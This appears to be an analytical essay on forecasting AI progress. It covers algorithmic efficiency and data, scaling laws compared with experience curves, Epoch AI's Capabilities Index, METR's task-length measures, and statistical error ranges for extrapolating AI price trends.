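Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on data, which may account for most of the recent progress. Beren Millidge made this argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Ho largely accepts it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly gains would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to explain a gain that large. But over the same years, developers moved from loosely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often synthetic text, and began spending billions of dollars on data.

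Ho notes that models improved a good deal in the year before February 2026 although training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement, but gains that appear only as compute grows can't. Millidge sees signs that new architectures and optimizers have recently begun to matter more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the argument directly. They took one published model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 training operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the 2019 data did, while the newest design gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the two gains combined.

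The two gains don't multiply, however. Their product is 44, but going from the 2019 design and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the effects on scores can add up without the savings in compute multiplying.

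Small models may also benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered data. Patel and Han suggest that a large model has enough capacity to also learn from poor text, and that strict filtering would force it to repeat the same text many times. They add that a design can be valuable without saving compute, for example by preventing very large training runs from failing. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that data matters more than design at the frontier.

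Steven Byrnes estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that, apart from the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's proportions, improvements to the core learning method have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the progress to methods for handling long texts, tuning software to particular hardware, better data, and new abilities such as reasoning that are hard to express as savings in compute.

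Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. That is a 600-fold fall in cost. Byrnes divides it as follows:

6 (hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (software tuning) × 8 (data) = 600

Only the total was measured; the individual factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. Still, the example shows that a seemingly steady fall in cost can come from several unrelated sources. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

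Software tuning also creates a risk of counting the same progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and can use only 40% until its engineers restore the figure to 60%. The engineers might call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% has already included that gain. Byrnes suspects that such double counting contributes to an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better methods improve efficiency about fourfold a year.

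### Whether this is a Moore's law

Algorithmic efficiency resembles Moore's law less closely than the fitted trend suggests. Cheaper transistors benefit a buyer of one chip as well as a buyer of a million, but the benefit of the Transformer depends on the size of the training run. At 2023 budgets, the Transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. A smooth curve fitted to this history may mainly show how steadily developers increased their budgets, and forecasters can't use it to predict when the next change of that size will come.

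Progress in other algorithms also commonly depends on scale. Ho and colleagues cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which 30–43% improved faster than hardware on problems with a million elements, while many others stagnated. Gains were generally larger for larger problems. In another comparison, 2019 programs for solving logic problems, running on 1999 computers, solved about as many problems as early-2000s programs did on 2019 computers. Algorithms can thus improve as fast as hardware for two decades, but each measured rate applies only to a particular task and problem size.

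The case for the analogy is stronger than these objections imply. Moore's law also looks uneven up close, and it too depended on growing research effort. If compute keeps growing as before, the combined trend may be useful for forecasting whether efficiency gains came from new ideas or from using old ones at larger scale.

The best evidence for a steady trend comes from Patel and Han, because they held compute fixed and started after the Transformer was in use. They found a 1.57-fold yearly gain, which means efficiency doubled about every 18 months, faster than Moore's law. The full rate is probably higher, because their figure excludes reasoning, synthetic data and designs that help only at larger scale. But much of the gain came from better selection from the same stock of web pages, which can't continue indefinitely.

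The choice of rate for efficiency gains matters most if growth in compute slows. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and doubles about every three months. If compute stopped growing and this did not slow efficiency gains, effective compute would double every seven to eight months. If efficiency then improved only at the rate that Patel and Han measured, doubling would take a year and a half.

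## Turning inputs into capability: scaling laws, benchmarks and task length

Effective compute measures what developers put into a model. Forecasting what the model will be able to do also requires a scale for measuring results and a formula that connects inputs to those results. The most precise formulas are scaling laws for prediction error, which researchers usually call loss. Some loss remains no matter how much compute is used, and the loss above that minimum is called reducible loss.

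### A scaling law as an experience curve

Researchers often start from a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

loss = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is again the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6ND. A developer with a fixed budget must divide it between a larger model and more data. The best division, as Lu (2026) explains in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms then shrink as the same power of compute:

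loss − E = K·C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α+β)

If α and β are both 0.1, κ is 0.05. κ is smaller than either exponent because each increase in compute is split between more parameters and more data.

Wright's law, cost = a·Q^(−b), where Q is cumulative production, has the same form as the scaling law relating a model's loss to compute. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) treats 0.048 as a typical exponent for large language models. If reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.048), where C is compute, each doubling of compute cuts it by 1 − 2^(−0.048), or 3.3%. Solar modules have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, while a developer would need about 100 times as much compute to cut reducible loss by 20%.

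Reducible loss falls slowly as compute increases, but AI developers are increasing compute quickly. With compute growing fivefold a year, reducible loss falls by 1 − 5^(−0.048), or 7.4%, a year and halves in nine years. If algorithmic efficiency also improves threefold a year, the loss falls by 12% a year and halves in a little over five years. A constant growth rate in compute therefore makes reducible loss decline exponentially over time, just as a constant growth rate in production turns Wright's law into Moore's law.

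The exponent depends on how much of the loss one considers irreducible, because a higher floor leaves a smaller remainder, which falls by a larger percentage. Lu's 2025 paper applies an exponent of 0.048 to the entire loss, while the 2026 paper applies 0.063 to the part above the floor, which gives a 4.3% cut per doubling. The exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers gives 6.2%. All of these rates are far below the rate for solar modules.

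### Where the likeness ends

Cumulative production counts every unit an industry has ever made, while the compute in a scaling law measures the size of a single training run. Boeing's workers built later bombers in fewer hours because they had built earlier ones, but a developer who trains the same model twice, with the same data and methods, gets about the same loss both times. What developers learn from earlier runs shows up as higher algorithmic efficiency.

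Lu's 2025 model nevertheless adds up compute across successive projects, as if they were one long training run. This makes little difference while compute grows exponentially, because the total grows at the same rate, but it would matter if growth stopped. With constant power and efficiency, Lu's formula gives an 11% fall in loss over ten years, while a scaling law for separate runs of constant size gives no fall.

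Scaling laws also differ from experience curves in that each further improvement takes more compute, whereas each unit on an experience curve costs less than the one before. The compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to (loss − E)^(−1/κ). With κ = 0.048, the exponent is about −21, so cutting reducible loss (loss − E) by 10% takes nine times as much compute. Lu concludes that developers can continue scaling only if hardware, algorithms and software keep getting more efficient. In the 2025 model, cutting the loss by about a third takes 3,000 times as much compute. At constant power, this would take 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years, but only six if it doubled every six months.

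Loss also does not measure usefulness. It is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are routine. A model that learns to predict the few tokens on which a proof or program depends may become much more useful while its average loss barely changes.

### Claasen's law

Engineers faced a similar problem with computer chips. In 1999 Theo Claasen, chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that

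usefulness = log(technology)

Under this rule, exponential improvement in a technology produces only linear growth in its usefulness. Each doubling of a computer's memory, for example, adds the same amount of usefulness as the previous one.

The rule can't establish how many times more useful one computer is than another, because the answer depends on the unit of memory. A computer with 128 megabytes is seven doublings above one megabyte, so doubling its usefulness would take seven more doublings, to 16,384 megabytes. But it is 17 doublings above one kilobyte, and counting from there, doubling its usefulness would take 17 more, to almost 17 million megabytes. In either unit, each doubling of memory adds the same amount of usefulness.

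Claasen's law is a rule of thumb, and some uses don't follow it. A modern car is far more advanced than a Ford Model T but not much more useful for getting from one place to another. If only a complete result has value, as with a mathematical proof, usefulness may stay near zero through many doublings and then rise quickly.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

AI benchmarks have a shorter useful range than memory chips. Early models score close to zero on a hard test, and within a year or two of its release the best models may score close to 100%. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined many tests with the formula

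score = 1/(1 + exp(−s·(capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope s. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The researchers fitted these values to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. An early model and a recent one may have no informative test in common, but the fit can still compare them through other models that share tests with both.

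Epoch AI uses the same method for its Capabilities Index and sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula contains no dates, so it does not force the top index score to rise in a straight line over time. It does set the spacing of index scores, so that on any given benchmark, a gain of ten index points multiplies the odds implied by the model's benchmark score, score/(1 − score), by the same factor wherever the model started.

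Ho and colleagues also found that capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, the same form as Claasen's law. On their original scale, fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 0.27 units a year and better methods add about 0.3. The frontier rose 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By this estimate, if compute had stopped growing, progress would have continued at about half the speed, although the contribution of better methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

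A single index score can't describe every ability. The researchers note that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that required interpreting images. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ considerably on a particular job.

### One series of models, four shapes

The choice of scale determines whether progress looks slow, steady or explosive. The table follows a hypothetical series of models whose training compute grows fivefold a year. The loss column uses the exponent of 0.048 and ignores improvements in methods. The index rises 14 points a year, the odds of a correct answer on one benchmark grow tenfold a year, and the length of tasks the models can complete doubles with every five-point rise in the index.

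| Year | Reducible loss | Capability index | Score on one benchmark | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 1% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 93% | 114 | 9% | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 86% | 128 | 50% | 49 minutes |
| 3 | 79% | 142 | 91% | 5.6 hours |
| 4 | 73% | 156 | 99% | 39 hours |

Loss falls exponentially, the index rises linearly, the benchmark follows an S-curve and task length grows exponentially. Someone who watched only the benchmark would see a surge in the second and third years and a plateau in the fourth, although the index rose by the same amount each year.

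None of these scales is the one correct measure of ability. The essay *General capability* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line on the index helps predict future index scores, but it doesn't show that each year's models improve real work by the same amount.

### How METR measures task length

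METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to understand, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The first version combined three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The easiest set has 66 software steps that each take a person one to 30 seconds, while in the hardest, experts have eight hours to make progress on a problem.

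METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. Staff check the results for cheating and fit a curve that relates the chance of success to human time. One can write it as

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s)

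where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula behind the capability index, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If capability rises in a straight line on that scale, task length must grow exponentially.

The two measures move together. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their fit implies that task length doubles with roughly every 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb of about five points per doubling for horizons at 80% success. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes a little over four months.

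METR first reported a doubling time of seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. With the larger task set it introduced in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. The old tasks gave 165 days for the same period, so part of the faster pace came from changing the test. METR (2026) acknowledged that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

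The horizon measures task length by how long the task takes a person, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work without help. When agents finish a task, they are usually several times faster than a person. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

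### How reliable the task lengths are

The measurements are least certain for the strongest models, because those models fail few tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers 16 months of progress. METR later warned that this task set can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest.

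Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect individual models' horizons more than they affect the trend. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

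The more serious criticism is that METR's tasks differ from professional work. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can usually check the result. Professionals know the project but often have unclear goals and must deal with other people. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who knows little about the project. It also found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when software scored it.

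METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that these skills are becoming more difficult to test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities remained exponential, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

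### Whether the pace has changed

Epoch AI's index shows a clear acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the reasoning models that began with o1-mini in September 2024. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14. The reasoning line also starts almost five points higher, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the first line's pace.

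The size of the acceleration depends on where the earlier trend line starts. The best score barely rose in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so starting with GPT-4 makes the earlier pace look slow. Epoch AI's previous estimate started in December 2021 and found gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterward.

The cause is less certain than the timing suggests. Ho and colleagues also dated the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. They measured a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under the twofold threshold they had set for detecting one. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

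A stronger test is whether an accelerating curve would have predicted later models' performance better than a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to early data and checked their forecasts over the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of four measures: the capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Progress was two to three times faster among reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the data can't establish whether the pace changed once or is still rising.

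The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and it showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent training at such conditions, although there is also little WeirdML data from before the reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Because their subject matter overlaps so much, they don't confirm the acceleration independently. *General capability* raises the possibility that a common measurement artifact explains the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons.

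Evidence of a further acceleration since 2025 comes mainly from inside the companies. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually low. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report was published. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with the frontier.

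OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index shows a smaller change. It has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Public models offer little support for a second acceleration. In Epoch AI's data to mid-August 2026, the trend line had reached 164.5 points, but no model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. As thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one can read the public record as a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models make that reading difficult.

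### Tests on real work

Benchmarks matter to most users only if higher scores lead to more finished work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeeded at tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

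METR's formula can convert these rates into rough time horizons. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths for the two groups, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. That is close to the pace on METR's own tasks. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, especially at 80%, which requires extrapolating to much shorter tasks.

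Naam also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at about nine minutes. The horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing. This objection is strong for work that needs high reliability, but weaker for work in which someone can easily reject a bad result and try again, because the 50% horizon has grown quickly.

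The gap between the two horizons also suggests that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty in real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of coding tasks for the systems that serve models. If some kinds of work remain hard even in small pieces, a model can improve greatly at long tasks without reaching 80% success on short ones. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

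The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work by giving agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

A score can climb quickly from such a low level without any change in the underlying pace. Suppose the score rose from 2.5% to 40% while the odds of success grew at a constant percentage rate. Halfway through the period it would be about 12%, so it would gain 9 points in the first half and 28 in the second, because an S-curve is steepest in the middle.

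## Extrapolating a trend and stating its error

Extending a trend as a straight line on a logarithmic graph is easier than estimating how far the outcome may fall from that line, which requires knowing how much such trends have deviated in the past. Farmer and Lafond estimated this from the cost records of 53 technologies, and their method also gives an error range for the price of AI.

### A random walk with drift

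The usual way to extend Moore's law is to fit a line to the logarithm of past costs and read the forecast off the line. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage makes solar panels unusually expensive one year, the forecast for the next year is still on the line. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that shocks last:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change in y), and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. A shock that makes panels 10% more expensive this year raises the forecast for every later year by 10%, because the forecast starts from the latest cost.

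To forecast τ years ahead, one adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value of y. The estimated drift is the average of the last m yearly changes. (In earlier formulas m stood for the rate of decline, but here it is the number of years of data.) The forecast can go wrong because new shocks arrive and because the estimated drift is inaccurate. The τ future shocks, each with variance K², add up to a variance of τK². The average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. The total is

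variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. Over longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift adds more to the error than future shocks do. With five years of data and a K of 0.1, the typical error is about 12% after one year, 37% after five years and a factor of 2.7 after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done for experience curves. For each technology and each possible starting year, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. In many technologies, a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. When they let 63% of each shock carry over into the next year,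 the formula matched the errors well at almost all horizons. But they chose 63% to produce this match, and direct estimates from the individual cost records average only about 25%.

Forecasts improved as the researchers used more years of data, up to the 16 they tried in their main comparison. Old data would mislead if rates of progress changed quickly, so this suggests the rates are fairly stable. At long horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, but few of the cost records are long enough to test this.

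The price of solar panels, for example, fell about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, with a K of 0.15. Extending the trend from $0.82 per watt in 2013 gives about $0.15 in 2030. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their estimate would be about 1% without the allowance for shocks that carry over.

Farmer and Lafond began their test with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs didn't fall significantly over the full record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster working partway through the record couldn't have known which technologies to drop. The measured errors therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and they understate the risk for a technology that has improved so far but may stop.

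### A three-year forecast for the price of AI

Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × rate

where the rate is the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. They had no prior reason to expect this relationship. One explanation they suggest is that investors in technology accept more risk in exchange for faster progress, and another is that fast progress amplifies fluctuations.

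A price that falls 13-fold a year has a rate of ln 13, or 2.56, which gives a K of 1.97. With five years of data and a three-year horizon, the standard error is

1.97 × √(3 + 9/5) = 4.31

The central forecast is a fall of 13³, or about 2,200-fold. Since exp(4.31) is about 75, a range of one standard error either side runs from about 30-fold to 160,000-fold. An answer that costs a dollar today would cost between 3 cents and 0.0006 cents. Under the model, there is a one-in-three chance that the result falls outside this range, and a 4% chance that the price doesn't fall at all. If shocks carry over at the rate Farmer and Lafond chose, the range widens to between 10-fold and 460,000-fold.

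These numbers depend on extending the formula for K far beyond the data it was fitted to. The price of AI has fallen three times as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell the fastest among the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a power law to the same data, K = 0.51 × rate^0.72. The two formulas give almost the same K for solar panels, but for AI the power law gives 1.0, about half what the other formula gives.

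One can also estimate K from AI prices. Epoch AI recorded the lowest price per million tokens at which a model matched GPT-3's score on the MMLU test. The price was $60 on 20 November 2021, $20 a year later, $0.56 the year after that and $0.07 in November 2024. The yearly falls were 3-fold, 36-fold and 8-fold, and the standard deviation of their logarithms gives a K of 1.25. But the price fell to $0.20 on 1 December 2023. Using the price on each 1 December instead gives falls of 3-fold, 100-fold and 3-fold, which raises K to 2.0.

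The table repeats the three-year forecast with each value of K, keeping the 13-fold rate and the five years of data.

| Source of K | K | One standard error either side of 2,200-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 53 technologies, straight-line fit | 1.97 | 30-fold to 160,000-fold |
| 53 technologies, power-law fit | 1.0 | 250-fold to 20,000-fold |
| AI price each 20 November | 1.25 | 140-fold to 34,000-fold |
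| AI price each 1 December | 2.0 | 25-fold to 190,000-fold |

Three yearly changes are too few to choose between these values. When K comes from the same short record as the drift, the error follows a Student t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution. With three changes, a 95% range extends 4.3 standard errors either way instead of two, and the expected squared error is infinite. Farmer and Lafond therefore never used fewer than four changes.

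Moving the sampling date by eleven days matters this much because AI prices fall in steps, when new models arrive. Zhu found that February and September 2025 accounted for half of the total change in a price index from January 2025 to July 2026. Monthly data would add observations, but they wouldn't show how much the pace varies from year to year.

The model also assumes a constant drift, but Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declined evenly on a logarithmic scale over those two years and then held steady, a newly reached score would become about 1,700 times cheaper in three years, close to the central forecast. A score that models first reached two years ago would become only about 100 times cheaper over the next three years. A forecaster who knows a score's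 age should use the rate for that age, which removes an error that the formula treats as random.

The range is wide, but even a 30-fold fall in price over three years is about 3.1-fold a year, which is faster than the cost of DNA sequencing fell. Someone planning a product can reasonably expect a fixed level of AI performance to get much cheaper, but the 2,200-fold figure is too uncertain to budget around.

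A forecast can also be based on inputs instead of time. Lafond and colleagues tested their version of the error formula for experience curves on 51 products and technologies. They treated future production as known, so the error range leaves out uncertainty about production. They recommend using a trend over time for business-as-usual forecasts, and an experience curve for judging policies, provided that production actually lowers costs. An AI forecast based on compute would similarly leave out the chance that investors stop paying for more compute.

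### How older trends ended or bent

A forecast made in 2000 by extending past trends in computer chips would have been roughly right about the number of transistors per chip but badly wrong about clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, so a chip with more of them would use no more power per unit of area. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, let designers raise clock speeds with each generation. By the mid-2000s they could not lower voltages much further without transistors leaking too much current, and heat kept clock speeds at a few billion cycles a second. The number of transistors per chip kept growing, and designers used them to put several processor cores on each chip.

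The cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year over the 38 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, but the decline later slowed. In the 2010s, manufacturing became so complicated that the higher cost of processing each silicon wafer offset much of the saving from fitting more transistors on it. Density was also growing more slowly. The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* quotes Intel's chief executive as saying in 2015 that the company's pace was closer to two and a half years than two. If that refers to the doubling time, density growth had slowed from 41% to 32% a year.

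The fall in DNA sequencing costs sped up and then slowed down. Around 2008, laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 20-fold in a year. A few years later, the cost barely changed for several years. It fell 2.3-fold a year on average in Farmer and Lafond's data, which cover 13 years from 2001 and include the sudden drop. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a report on Epoch AI's price study, gives an average of 1.84-fold a year from 2001 to 2025. Together, the two averages imply that the cost fell only about 1.5-fold a year after Farmer and Lafond's data end.

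A forecaster who extrapolated the first 12 yearly changes over another 12 years would have expected sequencing to become 24,000 times cheaper. It became roughly 100 times cheaper. Sequencing costs had been so erratic, with a K of 0.83, that this miss equals only 1.4 standard errors. The central forecast was far too optimistic, but the stated range would have included the result.

The cost per kilowatt-hour of nuclear power in the United States has generally risen two- or threefold since the early plants, according to Farmer and Lafond, and for several decades experts' forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. The cost of building coal plants had been falling but began to rise around 1980. Part of the reason is that later plants were cleaner and safer, which costs more, so they weren't quite the same product.

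Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks separately. They argue that their measured errors already include the breaks in their data, and that these breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is a fair defense of the error range for a typical technology, but it does not help predict which trend will break next.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

On a logistic S-curve with a ceiling L, the percentage growth rate falls steadily from its initial value g:

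growth rate = g·(1 − y/L)

where y is the quantity itself. The ceiling affects the data only through the ratio y/L, and early on this ratio is close to zero. The table follows three quantities that start at 1 and initially double about every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

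An error of a few percent would hide the differences between the curves in year 3, but by year 10 the highest value is 11 times the lowest.

Random shocks make the bend even harder to see. An average growth rate measured over m years has a standard error of K/√m. Suppose the number of watts of solar panels a dollar buys follows an S-curve. When it reaches 10% of its ceiling, growth has slowed from 10% to 9% a year. With a K of 0.15, that change equals two standard errors only after (2 × 0.15/0.01)², or 900, years of data. Even a halving of the growth rate, which happens at half the ceiling, would take 36 years to detect. AI's high growth rate lets a slowdown be detected sooner. With a K of 1.25, detecting a halving would take about four years, but detecting a slowdown of a tenth would still take about 95.

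Curve-fitting can't locate a distant ceiling, so people who predict one need other evidence. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* cites limits on chips, algorithms and data, the slow pace of real-world experiments, and the unpredictability of the world. It argues that a single binding constraint is enough to stop exponential growth, and concludes that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who knows everything that humans have learned.

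The argument supports the claim that AI progress has a ceiling much better than it supports any estimate of where that ceiling is. One reader replied that progress will probably follow an S-curve but level off far above human ability, partly because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and computers work much faster. The essay's author also conceded that the case for a limit on algorithms was the weakest part of the argument. People learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much better algorithms are possible.

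### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves. In the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and a 2001 essay, Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which people invent a new technology whenever an old one approaches its limits, so the overall trend continues. The essay predicted that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

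Kurzweil uses a mathematical model to explain why the trend should also speed up. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the amount of computing people do. That amount is their spending multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys, so the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to spending. If spending is constant, growth is exponential. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the curve bends upward on a logarithmic scale, though unlike a hyperbola it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

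The history of computing supports the claim about successors. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. According to Pplware, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about 1.51 each year from 1940 to 2001, or roughly 80 billion in total. Farmer and Lafond cite two studies that found faster-than-exponential improvement in computers over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be only an approximation that holds over 50 years or less.

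The recent record doesn't support further acceleration. Epoch AI found a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar between Nvidia's P100 and GB300. That is 1.49-fold a year, no faster than the average from 1940 to 2001. Spending on computing is far higher now than for most of that earlier period, so Kurzweil's model predicts much faster growth. AI chips and general-purpose computers are different products, but this difference is unlikely to hide a large acceleration.

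Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over when an old one stalls also fits computing better than it fits energy. By about 1980, coal plants had stopped getting cheaper and nuclear plants were becoming more expensive. Solar panels, which first powered a satellite in 1958, eventually provided a successor, but Farmer and Lafond found that solar power did not roughly match nuclear power in cost until around 2014. A successor can arrive decades after the old technology stalls, and Kurzweil's law gives no way to predict the delay.

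### Recent AI forecasts and their results

AI developers quickly found a successor to earlier models in reasoning models, which have improved more than twice as fast as other models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (2026). *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicted that progress would soon flatten, but so far it has not on this measure.

The philosopher Toby Ord also forecast slower progress. He argued that reasoning models gain mostly by thinking for longer, which users have to pay for with every answer. Epoch AI replied that this expense might not last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, and that there is little evidence about how reinforcement learning scales. The index can't settle this dispute because it records the best scores regardless of cost.

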